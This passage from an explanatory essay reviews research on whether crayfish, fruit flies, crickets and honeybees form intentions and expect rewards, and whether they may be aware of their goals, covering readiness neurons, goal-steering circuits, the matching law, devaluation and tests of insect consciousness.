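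Some of the neurons became active more than a second before a crayfish walked spontaneously. Kagaya and Takahata called this a readiness discharge, because it resembles the activity that precedes voluntary movement in vertebrates. When a stimulus made the animal walk, these neurons stayed inactive and others became active instead. Electrically stimulating the different groups produced different types of walking, which is further evidence that crayfish have separate pathways for starting to walk spontaneously and for responding to a touch.

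The readiness neurons fired in the same way whichever direction the crayfish was about to walk. Kagaya (2012) reports in *Neural circuit mechanisms for controlling voluntary behavior in crayfish* that neurons linked to a particular direction became active later. The brain seems to prepare to walk before it selects a direction. Other neurons kept firing throughout the walk, and three fired to end it. Kagaya and Takahata also found one "veto" neuron that could cancel the effect of the readiness discharge.

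#### Excitation followed by inhibition

A neuron might become active before a movement because of its own chemistry, as pacemaker cells in the heart do, or because other neurons excite it. It could also be responding to signals from legs that have already begun to tense. To find out which, Kagaya and Takahata (2011), in *Sequential Synaptic Excitation and Inhibition Shape Readiness Discharge for Voluntary Behavior*, recorded the voltage inside the readiness neurons.

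Kagaya and Takahata found that other neurons first excite a readiness neuron, making it fire, and then inhibit it. Scientific American's *Consider the crayfish* describes the firing as dropping off once the legs start moving. The readiness neurons also have side branches that appear to activate nearby neurons, which may feed activity back into the circuit. Such a loop could sustain the excitation for much longer than a single input would. Kagaya and Takahata conclude that the whole sequence can take place within the brain, without feedback from the nerve centres further down the body.

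This explains how the discharge gets its shape, but not why it starts at one moment and not another.

#### Does the whole brain produce the build-up?

A later study, *Self-Organized Criticality Explains* (2022), proposes that no particular site starts the walk. Its model is a pile of sand, built by dropping grains one at a time onto a grid. When a square has four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its neighbours, which may then topple too. Very little happens at first, but eventually so many squares are close to toppling that the next grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche across the whole grid. Physicists call this state self-organised criticality because the pile reaches it without anyone adjusting it.

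If a brain works like a sandpile, small bursts of activity will occasionally spread widely enough to start a movement. The grain that sets off an avalanche is no different from the others, so there would be no point in looking for a special neuron behind the decision to move.

The researchers recorded from various neurons in crayfish brains and found signs of criticality, including bursts of synaptic activity whose sizes followed patterns like those in vertebrates. They also took voltage recordings from seemingly unrelated neurons in different animals and aligned them to the moment each animal began to walk. The average of these recordings looked like a readiness potential. The sandpile model produced a similar build-up without being designed to. Like the accumulator model of Schurger and colleagues, it shows that a smooth rise before a movement does not have to come from a process that is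 preparing the movement.

The way sea snails move may be another sign of criticality. Kagaya, Nakano and Nakayama (2024) tracked 39 sea snails for 16 hours as they explored. The snails' speed fluctuated over many timescales, with slow changes larger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions that criticality would produce. But many systems that are not critical fluctuate this way too, so this result adds only a little support.

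Criticality would also explain part of the original finding. The experimenter decides when to touch a crayfish, so even if its readiness neurons fluctuate at random, their average activity before the touch will be flat. This flat activity is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have a special role in spontaneous walking. They also stayed inactive as the animal began to walk after a touch, while other neurons became active, and stimulating the two groups had different effects. These results are more informative because a general theory of fluctuations does not predict either of them.

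Both accounts could be partly right. Fluctuations across the brain may determine when the readiness neurons fire, and the wiring may determine what happens when they do.

### How the fly and the crayfish do on the four tests

The first test is whether the state persists without the stimulus. The fly's behaviour suggests that it does, since the fly heads in the direction the wind came from after the air has stopped. But the researchers did not record from the brain during the wind task, so we can't say which cells held the memory. During menotaxis, the FC2 bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term goal seemed not to change. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore suggest that the goal may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strength of connections to FC2 cells, and that the FC2 cells pass it on to the steering circuit.

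The crayfish's readiness discharge needs no obvious external stimulus and lasts for a second or more. It fades as the walk begins, and different neurons keep the animal walking.

Both states predict behaviour. When Mussells Pires and colleagues fed the recorded FC2 activity into their model, its output matched the flies' average turning well. In crayfish, the discharge comes before spontaneous walking, but recordings aligned to the start of a walk don't show how often the same activity occurs when the animal stays still. The veto neuron suggests that the activity may sometimes occur without a walk following.

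The third test, changing the state to see whether behaviour changes, produced the most impressive results. Moving the FC2 bump sent flies in a new direction, and the change in direction matched the distance the bump had moved. No human experiment on intention so far has shown such a precise relationship between the content of a state and what the subject does next. Stimulating the crayfish readiness neurons also produced walking, but this is weaker evidence about content because those neurons do not specify a direction.

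The fourth test is harder for both animals to meet. As the fly turns toward its goal, the difference in activity between its left and right PFL3 cells disappears and it stops turning, but the goal remains. Intentions can also persist after people act on them, as when someone who intends to stay on a diet skips dessert. Still, these experiments do not show that the fly's goal ends because the fly has achieved something. In the crayfish, some neurons fire to end a walk, but we don't know what the walk was for, so we can't tell whether it ended because the animal had achieved its goal.

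The fly therefore has a state that selects a direction and keeps behaviour directed towards it, which meets the functional definition of an intention. The crayfish's readiness discharge is better described as preparation, because it selects walking over standing still but there is no evidence that it encodes a goal.

### Is the fly's goal just a setpoint?

The thermostat also passed many of these tests. A sceptic could say that the fly's goal is a number that the circuit compares with another, and that calling it an intention adds nothing. Westeinde and colleagues themselves compare the circuit to a motor that keeps a device at a chosen angle.

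Mussells Pires and colleagues consider what a fly could do with the simplest version of the circuit, a single pair of PFL3 cells. Such a fly would have a fixed setpoint. It would always settle midway between the cells' two preferred headings and could never adopt a different goal. With 12 pairs and a movable FC2 bump, the same mechanism can steer the fly in any direction. The fly can also acquire a new direction from an event such as a gust of wind, and keep to it after the wind has gone.

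The goal is also separate from any particular movement. The same FC2 activity leads to a left turn, a right turn or no turn, depending on which way the fly is facing. It probably affects speed as well, since flies walked faster when they were lined up with the goal the laser had set. Unlike a basic thermostat, the fly can also pursue its goal more or less vigorously.

This evidence refutes the claim that the fly has only a fixed setpoint, but it doesn't distinguish the fly from every machine. A programmable thermostat can change its setpoint, and a ship's autopilot can hold any course and steer harder the further off course the ship is. If we define intention purely by function, we have to either accept that some machines hold very simple intentions or require more of an intention than selecting an action and keeping behaviour directed at it.

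Pacherie's list of functions suggests what more we might require. The fly's circuit clearly performs three of the four functions that apply once an action is due. It sustains the course, guides the turns and monitors the error. Whether it also initiates action is less clear. Flies that were standing still when the laser came on took longer to reach the new heading, or were less likely to reach it at all, so the goal signal seems better at steering a walking fly than at getting a stationary one to move.

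These experiments don't show FC2 cells performing the functions that come before an action, which are ending deliberation, prompting a plan and fitting one plan to another. The steering circuit compares one direction with another and doesn't represent steps to take on the way. If a wall blocked the fly's goal direction, the circuit would keep signalling it to turn towards the wall. Other parts of the fly's brain may help it get round the wall, but that would be a different ability and would need its own evidence.

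The circuit's goals are also limited to directions. A person can intend to go to a particular shop, which means turning back if she walks past it. These experiments tested only which way a fly should walk, not how far. Mussells Pires and colleagues speculate that the same circuit helps insects walk to a specific place, but some other part of the brain would have to keep updating the goal direction as the insect moved.

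The steering model also contains no prediction of what the fly will find if it keeps going. Its only error is the difference between two angles, which is zero as long as the fly stays on course. A fly could walk on course for hundreds of body lengths without finding food, and this circuit would signal no error.

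## Do insects expect rewards and the results of their own movements?

Flies steer with the central complex but learn about rewarding smells in another brain structure, the mushroom body, which links odours with what follows them. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) asked whether this learning depends only on the reward a fly receives or on how that reward compares with what the fly expected.

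One fly at a time walked through a Y-shaped arena, starting in an arm filled with clean air. Each of the other arms contained a different odour. When the fly reached the end of an arm where a reward was due, a half-second pulse of red light activated its sugar-sensing neurons. The fly sensed sugar without filling up, so it kept choosing for hundreds of trials.

In the main experiment, 18 flies each made 240 choices in three blocks of 80. Each odour had its own chance of gaining a reward, and these chances changed between blocks. Once a reward became available, it stayed until the fly collected it, so the longer a fly went without choosing an odour, the more likely that odour was to have a reward. For example, if an odour has a 20% chance of gaining a reward on each trial, there is a 67% chance that one will be waiting after five trials.

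### The matching law

Many animals in this situation follow a law that Richard Herrnstein formulated in 1961. If C is the number of times an animal chooses an option and R is the number of rewards it gets from that option, then

C_A / C_B = R_A / R_B

Suppose a fly chooses odour A 64 times and gets 40 rewards, and chooses odour B 16 times and gets 10. It has chosen A four times as often as B and received four times as many rewards from it. Both odours have therefore averaged 0.625 rewards per choice.

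The flies in the Y-shaped arena came close to this, though their choices were slightly less lopsided than the rewards. They were not just staying with an odour after a reward and switching after a failure, because they switched much more often than that strategy predicts. They also took 15 to 20 trials to settle after the chances of reward changed. A model in which the influence of past rewards faded over about seven trials, on average, predicted their choices best.

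So the flies used several past rewards, but they could have added these up without comparing any new reward with an expectation.

### Learning from the difference between reward and expectation

In the mushroom body, cells that respond to odours connect to output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids an odour. Rajagopalan and colleagues modelled these output neurons as making the fly reject an odour. When dopamine neurons signal a reward while the odour cells are active, the odour cells' connections to the output neurons weaken, and the fly is more likely to accept that odour next time. Flies whose odour cells lacked one type of dopamine receptor showed no detectable learning in the arena.

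The rule that best explained the flies' behaviour was

change in weight = η × (R − E) × S

The weight is the strength of the connection. R is the reward on this trial, E is the expected reward (an average of past rewards that gives recent ones more influence), and S is the activity of the odour cells. The learning rate, η, is negative because reward weakens the connection.

In a worked example, η is −0.2, both weights start at 1, and S is 1 for the chosen odour and 0 for the other. The expected reward starts at 0.5 and moves a quarter of the way towards each new result, which gives a timescale close to the one the researchers used when they fitted the rule to the flies.

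| Trial | Odour | Reward | Expected reward | Difference | Change in weight | New weight | New weight if the fly expects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0.72 | −0.72 | +0.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 0.54 | −0.54 | +0.11 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.12 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

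The reward on the second trial changes the weight less than the same reward did on the first, because the fly now expects more. On the third trial the fly expects a reward of 0.72 and gets none, so the connection strengthens and the fly becomes more likely to reject odour B. In the last column, where E is always zero, a missing reward leaves the weight unchanged. The weights there can only fall, so after many trials both will be very low and the fly will choose the two odours about equally, even if one brings much more reward.

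The rule also explains why the flies match. Let r_A = R_A / C_A and r_B = R_B / C_B be the average reward per choice of each odour. The weight for A drifts in proportion to r_A − E, and the weight for B in proportion to r_B − E, so both stop drifting only when r_A = r_B = E. The equality r_A = r_B is the matching law rearranged. If the fly chooses A too often, a reward will usually be available at B. Choices of B then bring more reward than expected, and the fly becomes more willing to accept B.

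#### Is it the reward or the odour that the fly expects?

Matching does not prove that flies expect rewards. Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung showed mathematically in 2006 that an animal will also match if its brain compares each sensory input with the average input but does not compare the reward with an expected one. In Rajagopalan and colleagues' simulations of the mushroom body, matching appeared when they subtracted the expected reward, the expected odour or both, but not when they subtracted neither.

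To separate these possibilities, the researchers rewarded flies by shining light on the dopamine neurons themselves. This bypasses any earlier step that subtracts the expected reward, so the dopamine signal should be the same however much reward the fly expects. If flies learn by comparing odours with expected odours, they should still match. If they learn by comparing rewards with expected rewards, their weights should only fall, as in the last column of the table.

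The simulations predicted that such a fly would choose the better odour about 75% of the time when the other was never rewarded, but only about 50% of the time when the chances of reward were 80% and 20%. Real flies chose at almost exactly these rates. Another 26 flies given the same kind of reward in the three-block task matched their choices to rewards much less closely than flies whose sugar-sensing neurons had received the light.

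Both kinds of reward produced similar learning in a circular arena, so Rajagopalan and colleagues argue that the light did not activate the dopamine neurons less well, even though they lie deep in the brain. Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, later found that flies disliked activation of the whole population of reward dopamine neurons while it was happening, even as they learned to like whatever accompanied it. The flies in the Y-shaped arena may therefore have performed poorly partly because the "reward" was unpleasant. This explanation is harder to dismiss, although it would not obviously produce the particular percentages that the model predicted.

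Nobody recorded from the dopamine neurons during the task, so the expected reward is inferred from a model that fits the flies' choices. The rule without any expectation fitted some flies better, and these flies tended to match less closely, as the theory predicts.

Experiments on crickets provide independent evidence that insects learn from prediction errors. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews experiments on blocking, which researchers first found in rats. If an animal already knows that one signal predicts a reward, and a second signal then accompanies the first, the animal learns little about the second. Although the reward follows the second signal every time, it is no longer a surprise. Crickets show blocking too. Drug experiments suggest that neurons releasing octopamine, a chemical related to noradrenaline, signal the prediction error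 when the reward is water.

### Rewards that are better or worse than before

Honeybees remember whether a source of food has been improving. In *Learning reward expectations in honeybees*, Gil, De Marco and Menzel (2007) trained free-flying bees to find sugar at coloured artificial flowers. One or two days later, when the flowers were empty, bees that had received increasing rewards spent more time inspecting them. According to the researchers, these bees had not eaten more or faster, or formed a stronger link between colour and sugar. In *Reward expectations in honeybees*, Gil (2010) concludes that bees use long-term expectations to regulate how much time and energy they put into foraging.

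The same group then tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory. In *Does an Insect's Unconditioned Response to Sucrose Reveal Expectations of Reward?*, Gil, Menzel and De Marco (2008) strapped bees into small tubes and gave them three drops of sugar solution. Some bees received 0.4, 1 and 1.6 microlitres, others received the same drops in reverse order, and the rest received three equal drops. The next day, they touched each bee's antenna with sugar and timed how quickly the bee extended its proboscis (tongue).

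Bees with rising rewards responded fastest. Memory of the last drop alone doesn't explain this, because bees that had received 1.6 microlitres every time were slower. The total doesn't explain it either, because it was the same for rising and falling rewards. But the bees were responding to sugar that was already touching them, so the experiment may show memory strengthening a reflex rather than a prediction of what is coming. Falling rewards also had no effect, which is surprising if bees expect a trend to continue. The researchers suggest that the response may be more sensitive to improvements than to declines, or that the reflex was too strong for them to detect a change.

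#### Disappointed bees

In other experiments, bees do respond to a smaller reward than usual. Wiegmann and Smith (2009), in *Incentive Relativity and the Specificity of Reward Expectations in Honey Bees*, gave 80 harnessed bees five trials in which an odour came before a drop of sugar solution, at 40% for half the bees and 10% for the rest. All the bees then had five trials in which a different odour, under a different colour of light, came before the 10% solution. In a final test without sugar, 32 of the 40 bees that had received only the weak solution extended their proboscis to the second odour, compared with 16 of the 40 that had started with the strong one. Of those that had started with the strong solution, 34 still responded to the first odour, so they were not simply full.

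A second experiment suggests a simpler explanation for this apparent disappointment. Wiegmann and Smith fed some bees strong sugar solution in the dark, with no odour to signal it. These bees also responded less when they later learned to associate an odour with a weak solution. A bee could do this by comparing the sugar it is tasting with sugar it remembers, without predicting anything before the sugar arrives.

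Wiegmann and Smith describe an earlier experiment by Patricia Couvillon and Jeff Bitterman that is better evidence of prediction. Bees alternated between a target with a 50% sugar solution and another with a 20% solution. When both targets then contained the 20% solution, bees feeding at the target that had held 50% were more disturbed than bees feeding at the other. All the bees had been eating both solutions, so the difference must have come from what they had learned about each target.

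Fruit flies also seem to judge an option by what else is available. *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions* describes how a female may treat the same sugary surface as attractive or repulsive for laying eggs, depending on the alternative.

Bees can apparently use one event to predict a different one some minutes later. Kheradmand, Richardson-Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Honey Bees Can Use Sequence Learning to Predict Rewards*, trained bees on a pattern in which a visual cue that was unrewarded on one visit was rewarded on the next. The bees picked the right food source more often than chance. People usually need to be aware of a cue to use an arbitrary rule about what it predicts, but this experiment does not show whether bees do too.

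### Cancelling the sight of one's own turn

An animal can also expect the results of its own movements. If a gust turns a flying insect to the right, the scene slides left across its eyes, and a reflex turns the insect back. This keeps the insect on course, but the scene also slides left when the insect turns right on purpose. Unless something prevents it, the reflex would undo every deliberate turn.

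In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the brain subtracts the visual motion that a turn will cause, using a copy of the command to turn that they called an efference copy. *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes how they tested this by rotating a fly's head 180 degrees, so that the scene appeared to move the opposite way. Once the fly started to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

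Suppose a fly turns right at 50 degrees a second. The scene slides left at 50, and the brain subtracts the 50 it predicted, leaving the reflex nothing to correct. With the head rotated, the scene slides right at 50 instead, and subtracting the predicted 50 to the left gives an apparent slide of 100 to the right. The reflex follows this apparent motion and turns the fly further right, which makes the scene slide again. If the brain had switched the reflex off during turns, rotating the head would not have made the fly circle.

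Kim, Fitzgerald and Maimon (2015) recorded this signal in neurons that help flies keep their gaze steady. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, summarise the finding that an identified neuron received a movement-related signal that silenced it during rapid turns in tethered flight. They then recorded from nine types of these motion-sensitive cells and found that the silencing depended on direction.

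To predict what a fly will see when it turns, a signal must depend on the direction of the turn. A signal that shut down vision during every movement would stop the reflex without making such a prediction. Fischer and Schnell (2022), in *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers*, show that flies may do something closer to this when they escape an approaching object. During spontaneous turns, the signal in one group of cells has the right sign to counteract the visual motion that the turn will cause. During escape turns, the signal suppresses responses to motion whichever way the fly turns, and only in some of the cells.

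The efference copy in a spontaneous turn therefore fits the definition of an expectation better than the one in an escape turn does. It is also the only expectation in this section that researchers have measured directly in neurons while the animal was moving. But it adjusts one reflex, and these recordings give no reason to think the fly can use it for anything else.

### Do insects act on what they expect?

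"We found that flies are using expectation to assign value to their world," says Glenn Turner, one of the researchers on the matching study, in Janelia Research Campus' *Fruit flies offer clues to how brains make reward-based decisions* (2023). This fairly describes the learning rule, but the expectation is limited. The expected reward is one average over both odours, so the fly cannot use it to predict which odour will be rewarded. It also changes only what the fly learns. The fly's choices depend on the weights, which record how readily to accept each odour but not that the odour leads to sugar.

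Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if the action is sensitive to whether it causes the outcome and to how much the animal currently values that outcome. For example, if you believe that a machine sells coffee, you will use it when you want coffee, but not when you don't or when you learn that it is broken.

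The usual test of the second criterion is devaluation. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, let it eat that food until it wants no more, and then see how often it presses when the lever delivers nothing. They withhold the food so that the rat can't learn from tasting it that pressing is no longer worthwhile. A rat that presses less must be combining what it learned earlier with what it wants now.

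*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an experiment that tested mice twice, once after they had filled up on the flavour they had earned by pressing and once after they had filled up on a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after eating the flavour they had earned. Being full could not explain this, because they were full both times.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* describes an experiment in which devaluing the food affected animals that had earned 120 rewards differently from those that had earned 360. With long training, lever pressing tends to become a habit that continues even when the animal no longer wants the food.

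#### Habits in crickets

Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues (2019), in *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect*, did a similar test with crickets. They kept the crickets without water for three days, then held an odour near their antennae before touching a drop of water to their mouths. After four such trials, thirsty crickets spent more time exploring the source of that odour than that of another. But crickets that drank their fill before the test showed no significant preference. Control experiments indicated that the crickets that had drunk could still smell, move and explore normally.

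Crickets that had four trials a day for three days, by contrast, preferred the odour even after drinking as much as they wanted. The spacing of the trials mattered rather than their number, because crickets that had 12 trials in one day, or six on each of two days, remained at least partly sensitive to devaluation.

A drug that blocks octopamine likewise abolished the preference after four trials but not after three days of training. Mizunami therefore suggests that the odour at first activates two pathways, one leading to the response and the other to neurons that signal the value of water. On this account, the cricket initially responds only when both are active, but with enough practice the first pathway becomes strong enough to produce the response on its own.

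Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if a devaluation procedure does not reduce the value of an outcome enough, researchers may mistake people's goal-directed actions for habits. This is less of a worry with the crickets, because the same amount of drinking removed the preference after shorter training.

The cricket's habit also differs from a mammal's. Habitual lever pressing in rats is more closely tied to the place where they learned it. Crickets trained in the light responded less in the dark after four trials, but equally in light and dark after three days, so their response came to depend less on the surroundings.

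#### Wanting the reward and knowing how to get it

Other insects also take account of a reward's current value. Mizunami reports that once researchers have paired sugar with bitter quinine, honeybees respond less to an odour that had predicted the sugar. He also reports that flies respond less to odours linked with sugar or water when they are sated with that reward. *A connectome of a learning and memory center* describes fly larvae that act on a memory linking an odour with sugar only if the remembered sugar is stronger than the sugar around them.

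These results appear to meet the second criterion, but a simple switch could produce the cricket result. If drinking turned off every response the cricket had learned with water, the cricket would stop approaching the odour without representing the water. The bee result is harder to explain this way, because pairing sugar with quinine changes the bee's experience of the sugar and does not depend on the bee being full.

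There is much less evidence that insects meet the first criterion. The crickets received water whatever they did, so they could not learn that an action caused it. In the Y-shaped arena, the fly's choice determined whether it got a reward, but the learning rule links the reward to the odour and has no term for the movement.

Fruit flies can learn to turn one way at a junction to get sugar, though in a test of 172 flies only the few that rested early in training did so. Flies that received sugar regardless of which way they turned did not learn to prefer one direction, but this would also happen if sugar simply strengthened whatever the fly had just done. A fly that knew that the turn led to sugar would make it less often once it was full, even before tasting the sugar again.

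## Can we tell whether an invertebrate is aware of its own goals?

Even if flies passed this test, we would not know whether they were aware of wanting sugar. The Utrecht pedestrians could have said that they had seen the signboard, so their denial was evidence that they lacked access. A fly can't answer questions, and we can't tell from its silence or from the goal signal in its brain whether it has access to its goal.

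Researchers have tried to get round this by asking whether insect brains have the mechanisms that experience requires, and whether insects can do things that people can do only when aware.

### Is the insect brain built for experience?

In 2016, the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued that insects have the capacity for subjective experience. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, explains that they built on Bjorn Merker's theory that the basis of human consciousness is in the midbrain, an evolutionarily old region beneath the cortex. The midbrain combines sensory information with the body's needs and movements into one model of the animal in its surroundings, which Barron and Klein think is enough for experience. Insects have no midbrain, but Barron and Klein argue that the insect brain's central complex does a similar job and so should also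 be enough.

The central complex contains the fly's compass and its goal signal, but the fly may not be aware of its goal, even if Barron and Klein are right that insects have the capacity for experience. *Insect consciousness* (Klein and Barron, 2016), a reply to 19 commentaries, distinguishes that capacity from the contents of experience and claims only that insects have the capacity. A fly might experience the blue bar on the screen but not the direction it is trying to go, just as a wide-awake person can correct a reach without noticing.

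#### Is the midbrain enough?

Birch thinks the evidence for Merker's theory is weak. Merker relied on children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turn towards things and seem to recognise their families. But these children have some cortex left, and they can't report what they experience. Barron and Klein also cite a study of people waking from anaesthesia, in which the midbrain seemed important. The researchers treated opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, although unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

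Blindsight is a further problem because patients with it have an intact midbrain but say they see nothing on one side. Some are vaguely aware of things there, but Allen-Hermanson (2016) argues that this awareness may depend on surviving parts of the visual cortex.

Klein and Barron reply that damage to the visual cortex removes some of the contents of experience but leaves the capacity for it. They add that losing a cortex differs from never having had one, since mammals may have come to rely on the cortex for functions that older brain regions once performed. This defence is reasonable, but it also weakens their own argument, because if people with brain damage are a poor guide to animals that never had a cortex, then what a person's midbrain can do without much cortex is also a poor guide to insects.

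Birch sees a dilemma in applying theories of consciousness to invertebrates. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, such as those for memory, planning and speech. The evidence for it is fairly good because it comes from people who can report their experiences. But no other animal has all the systems humans have, and the theory does not specify how many a brain could lack before the broadcast stopped producing experience. Less demanding theories, such as Merker's, can apply to insects, but their evidence comes from people who cannot report their experiences.

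#### Must a conscious brain monitor itself?

Other critics think a model of the animal in its surroundings is not enough for consciousness. In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, Key (2016) argues that a conscious nervous system must have "observer" networks that represent its own sensory processing. The fly's PFL3 cells compare its heading with its goal, but to meet Key's requirement, another network would have to represent that comparison.

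Klein and Barron reply that if Key means networks that summarise sensory signals or send feedback to earlier stages, insects do have them. They suspect he means something more, but nobody can look for it in a fly until he specifies what it is.

Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka also emphasise feedback in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness* (2026). They suggest that damage to V1 removes visual awareness because it disrupts the feedback that broadcasts visual information across the brain. Insects have dense feedback loops between their visual and central brain areas, which might broadcast visual information in a similar way with far fewer neurons.

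Schilling and Cruse (2016), in *Avoid the hard problem*, focus instead on whether an animal uses mental simulation to predict what will happen. The fly's steering circuit does not meet that standard because it predicts nothing. Hill (2016), in *Insects*, objects that the midbrain supports much more primitive behaviour than the kind that seems to depend on consciousness in people.

### Learning across a gap in time

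The best-studied behavioural test comes from conditioning. In delay conditioning, a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, and people learn to blink at the tone. In trace conditioning, the tone ends perhaps a second before the puff arrives, so the brain has to retain something of the tone in between. Birch describes experiments by Clark and Squire in which people who were distracted and did not notice how the tone and the puff were related still managed delay conditioning but not trace conditioning.

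Flies can learn through both trace and delay conditioning. Grover, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differential mechanisms underlie trace and delay conditioning in Drosophila*, trained flies in virtual reality to associate a visual cue with heat. In trace conditioning, ring neurons in the central complex stayed active during the gap between the cue and the heat. Distracting the flies reduced the accompanying dopamine activity in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning. One type of dopamine receptor was involved only in keeping the ring neurons active during the gap. According to *Mechanisms for bridging stimuli in Pavlovian trace conditioning in flies* (2022), a commentary on the study, distractions during the gap also disrupted learning.

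This resembles the human result, but we don't know that trace conditioning always needs awareness even in people. Other researchers have replicated the finding that awake people fail at it when they are unaware of the relationship. However, *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* (2024) cites reports of trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia, and *Fishnition* cites evidence of it with masked cues and in patients in a vegetative state. *In the Blink of an Eye* (2012) also describes Lovibond and Shanks's argument that studies claiming to show delay conditioning without awareness had underestimated people's awareness. If they are right, the contrast between the two kinds of learning would be a less useful test.

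A fairly simple mechanism could also bridge the gap between odour and shock. *Calcium in Kenyon Cell Somata* (2018) proposes that flies may remember an odour briefly through calcium in neurons of the mushroom body. If the extra calcium halved every five seconds, a quarter would be left ten seconds after the odour had gone, and a shock could still change the connections of the cells that contain it. A longer gap would produce weaker learning, whether or not the fly was aware of anything.

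The effect of distraction is more interesting because it suggests that flies need something like attention to keep the cue in memory. But a distracting stimulus might just suppress the ring neurons.

### Paying attention to one thing

Honeybees cannot learn to tell certain camouflaged shapes apart, even with a lot of training. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, report that bees succeed if they first learn the shapes without camouflage. This earlier learning seems to guide what they look for, which is a form of selective attention.

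People can direct their attention without being aware of what is directing it, as G.Y. did with cues on his blind side. Bees may be aware of what they attend to, but we can't infer that from their attention alone.

Chittka and colleagues also describe bumblebees that learned to avoid flowers with robotic spiders that briefly trapped them. The bees later inspected some safe flowers and rejected them, as if they had "hallucinated" a spider. But the bees may not have imagined a spider, because the attacks may just have made them leave on weaker evidence of one.

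### Weighing one motive against another

An animal that tolerates something harmful to get food, but only if the food is good enough, is trading off two motives. Some researchers treat such trade-offs as evidence of sentience, particularly pain, because the animal seems to compare how bad one thing feels with how good another is. Klein and Barron quote Robert Elwood's observation that crabs and their relatives make finely tuned decisions of this kind.

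Zalucki and colleagues examined the same argument for the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and concluded that trade-offs are not a criterion for subjective experience in worms. A worm could make trade-offs without subjective experience. For example, the smell of food might excite the neurons that move the worm forward, and a harmful chemical might inhibit them. The worm would then cross a weak barrier to reach a strong smell but turn back from a strong barrier, because those neurons add the two signals together.

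We don't know whether people can make such trade-offs without awareness. The masking experiments tested what people learned from a cue, not how they weighed a benefit against a drawback. Trade-offs are therefore a weaker marker of awareness than trace conditioning, for which there is at least some evidence that awareness matters in people.

Behaviour that looks like emotion can also mislead us. After repeated shocks they can't avoid, many animals stop trying to escape even when they could, which looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues point out that decapitated cockroaches also stop trying, but add that antidepressants relieve the condition in some intact insects and would be unlikely to work on an animal with a disconnected brain. This suggests that the brain is involved in intact insects, but not that they feel despair.

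### Could a bee tell us that it saw nothing?

Tamietto and colleagues point out that bees can do things that people with blindsight tend to find difficult, such as recognising by touch an object they have only seen. They think this should make us cautious about assuming that a small brain rules out visual awareness. But people with blindsight have lost visual information as well as awareness, and either loss could explain their poor performance. Some of the comparisons are also still predictions. Bees can tell groups of items apart by number, for example, but nobody has given an equivalent test to people or monkeys with blindsight.

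A more direct approach would be to adapt the monkey tests. Tamietto and colleagues suggest several, including a response that means "not a light", a cue that points away from the reward, and bets on whether a choice was right. In January 2026 these were still proposals, and the researchers reported no results from bees.

For the "nothing there" test, researchers would have to train a bee to visit a particular place for sugar only when no light had appeared. They would then need a way to make the bee visit that place even after a light had appeared, while leaving it able to locate the light when it had to choose between two positions. Removing V1 on one side did this in monkeys, but bees have no V1, and nobody knows which part of a bee's brain, if any, to disable instead. The researchers would also have to rule out caution as the explanation for the bee's choice, as Yoshida and Isa did with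 monkeys.

For the cueing test, bees would have to learn to fly to the side opposite a long flash, but mistakenly fly to the same side as a brief one. A bee can't report which flashes it missed, and we can't assume that a flash too brief for a person to notice is too brief for a bee.

Birch suggests a way to test for awareness without a report. In people, awareness seems to help with trace conditioning, with adapting quickly when a cue reverses its meaning, and perhaps with linking what they see to what they hear. If a single way of masking a cue stopped bees from doing any of these but left simple conditioning intact, this would be evidence both that the mask had worked and that these abilities depend on awareness in bees.

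This would be much better than any single test, but the weaker signal might explain the result, as with the monkeys' brief cues. Researchers would therefore have to show that bees could still use the masked cue in other equally hard tasks.

#### Bees that decline to answer

Klein and Barron describe an experiment that tested confidence in honeybees. The bees received a reward for a correct choice and bitter quinine for a wrong one, but could leave without choosing. They did better overall when they could leave, especially when the choice was difficult, so they seemed to leave when they were likely to be wrong.

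A person who did this might be aware of being unsure. But Klein and Barron, who did this laboratory work, warn that a bee might leave by default whenever the two options attract it equally, without needing to represent its own uncertainty.

#### A test for goals

All these tests concern what an insect perceives. To study its access to a goal, researchers could use the laser that moves the FC2 bump in a fly's brain to switch the bump between two positions. They would reward one odour when the bump was in the first position and a different odour when it was in the second. They would also swap the odours' sides at random, so that steering in the goal direction would not help the fly find the reward. They could test flies without the light-sensitive protein to check whether the laser light itself was the cue.

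If the flies learned this task, their goals would be available for something other than steering, which would be a limited form of access. Success would not show that they experienced their goals. If they failed, they might lack access, or the task might be too hard for them.

### Do scientists think insects are conscious?

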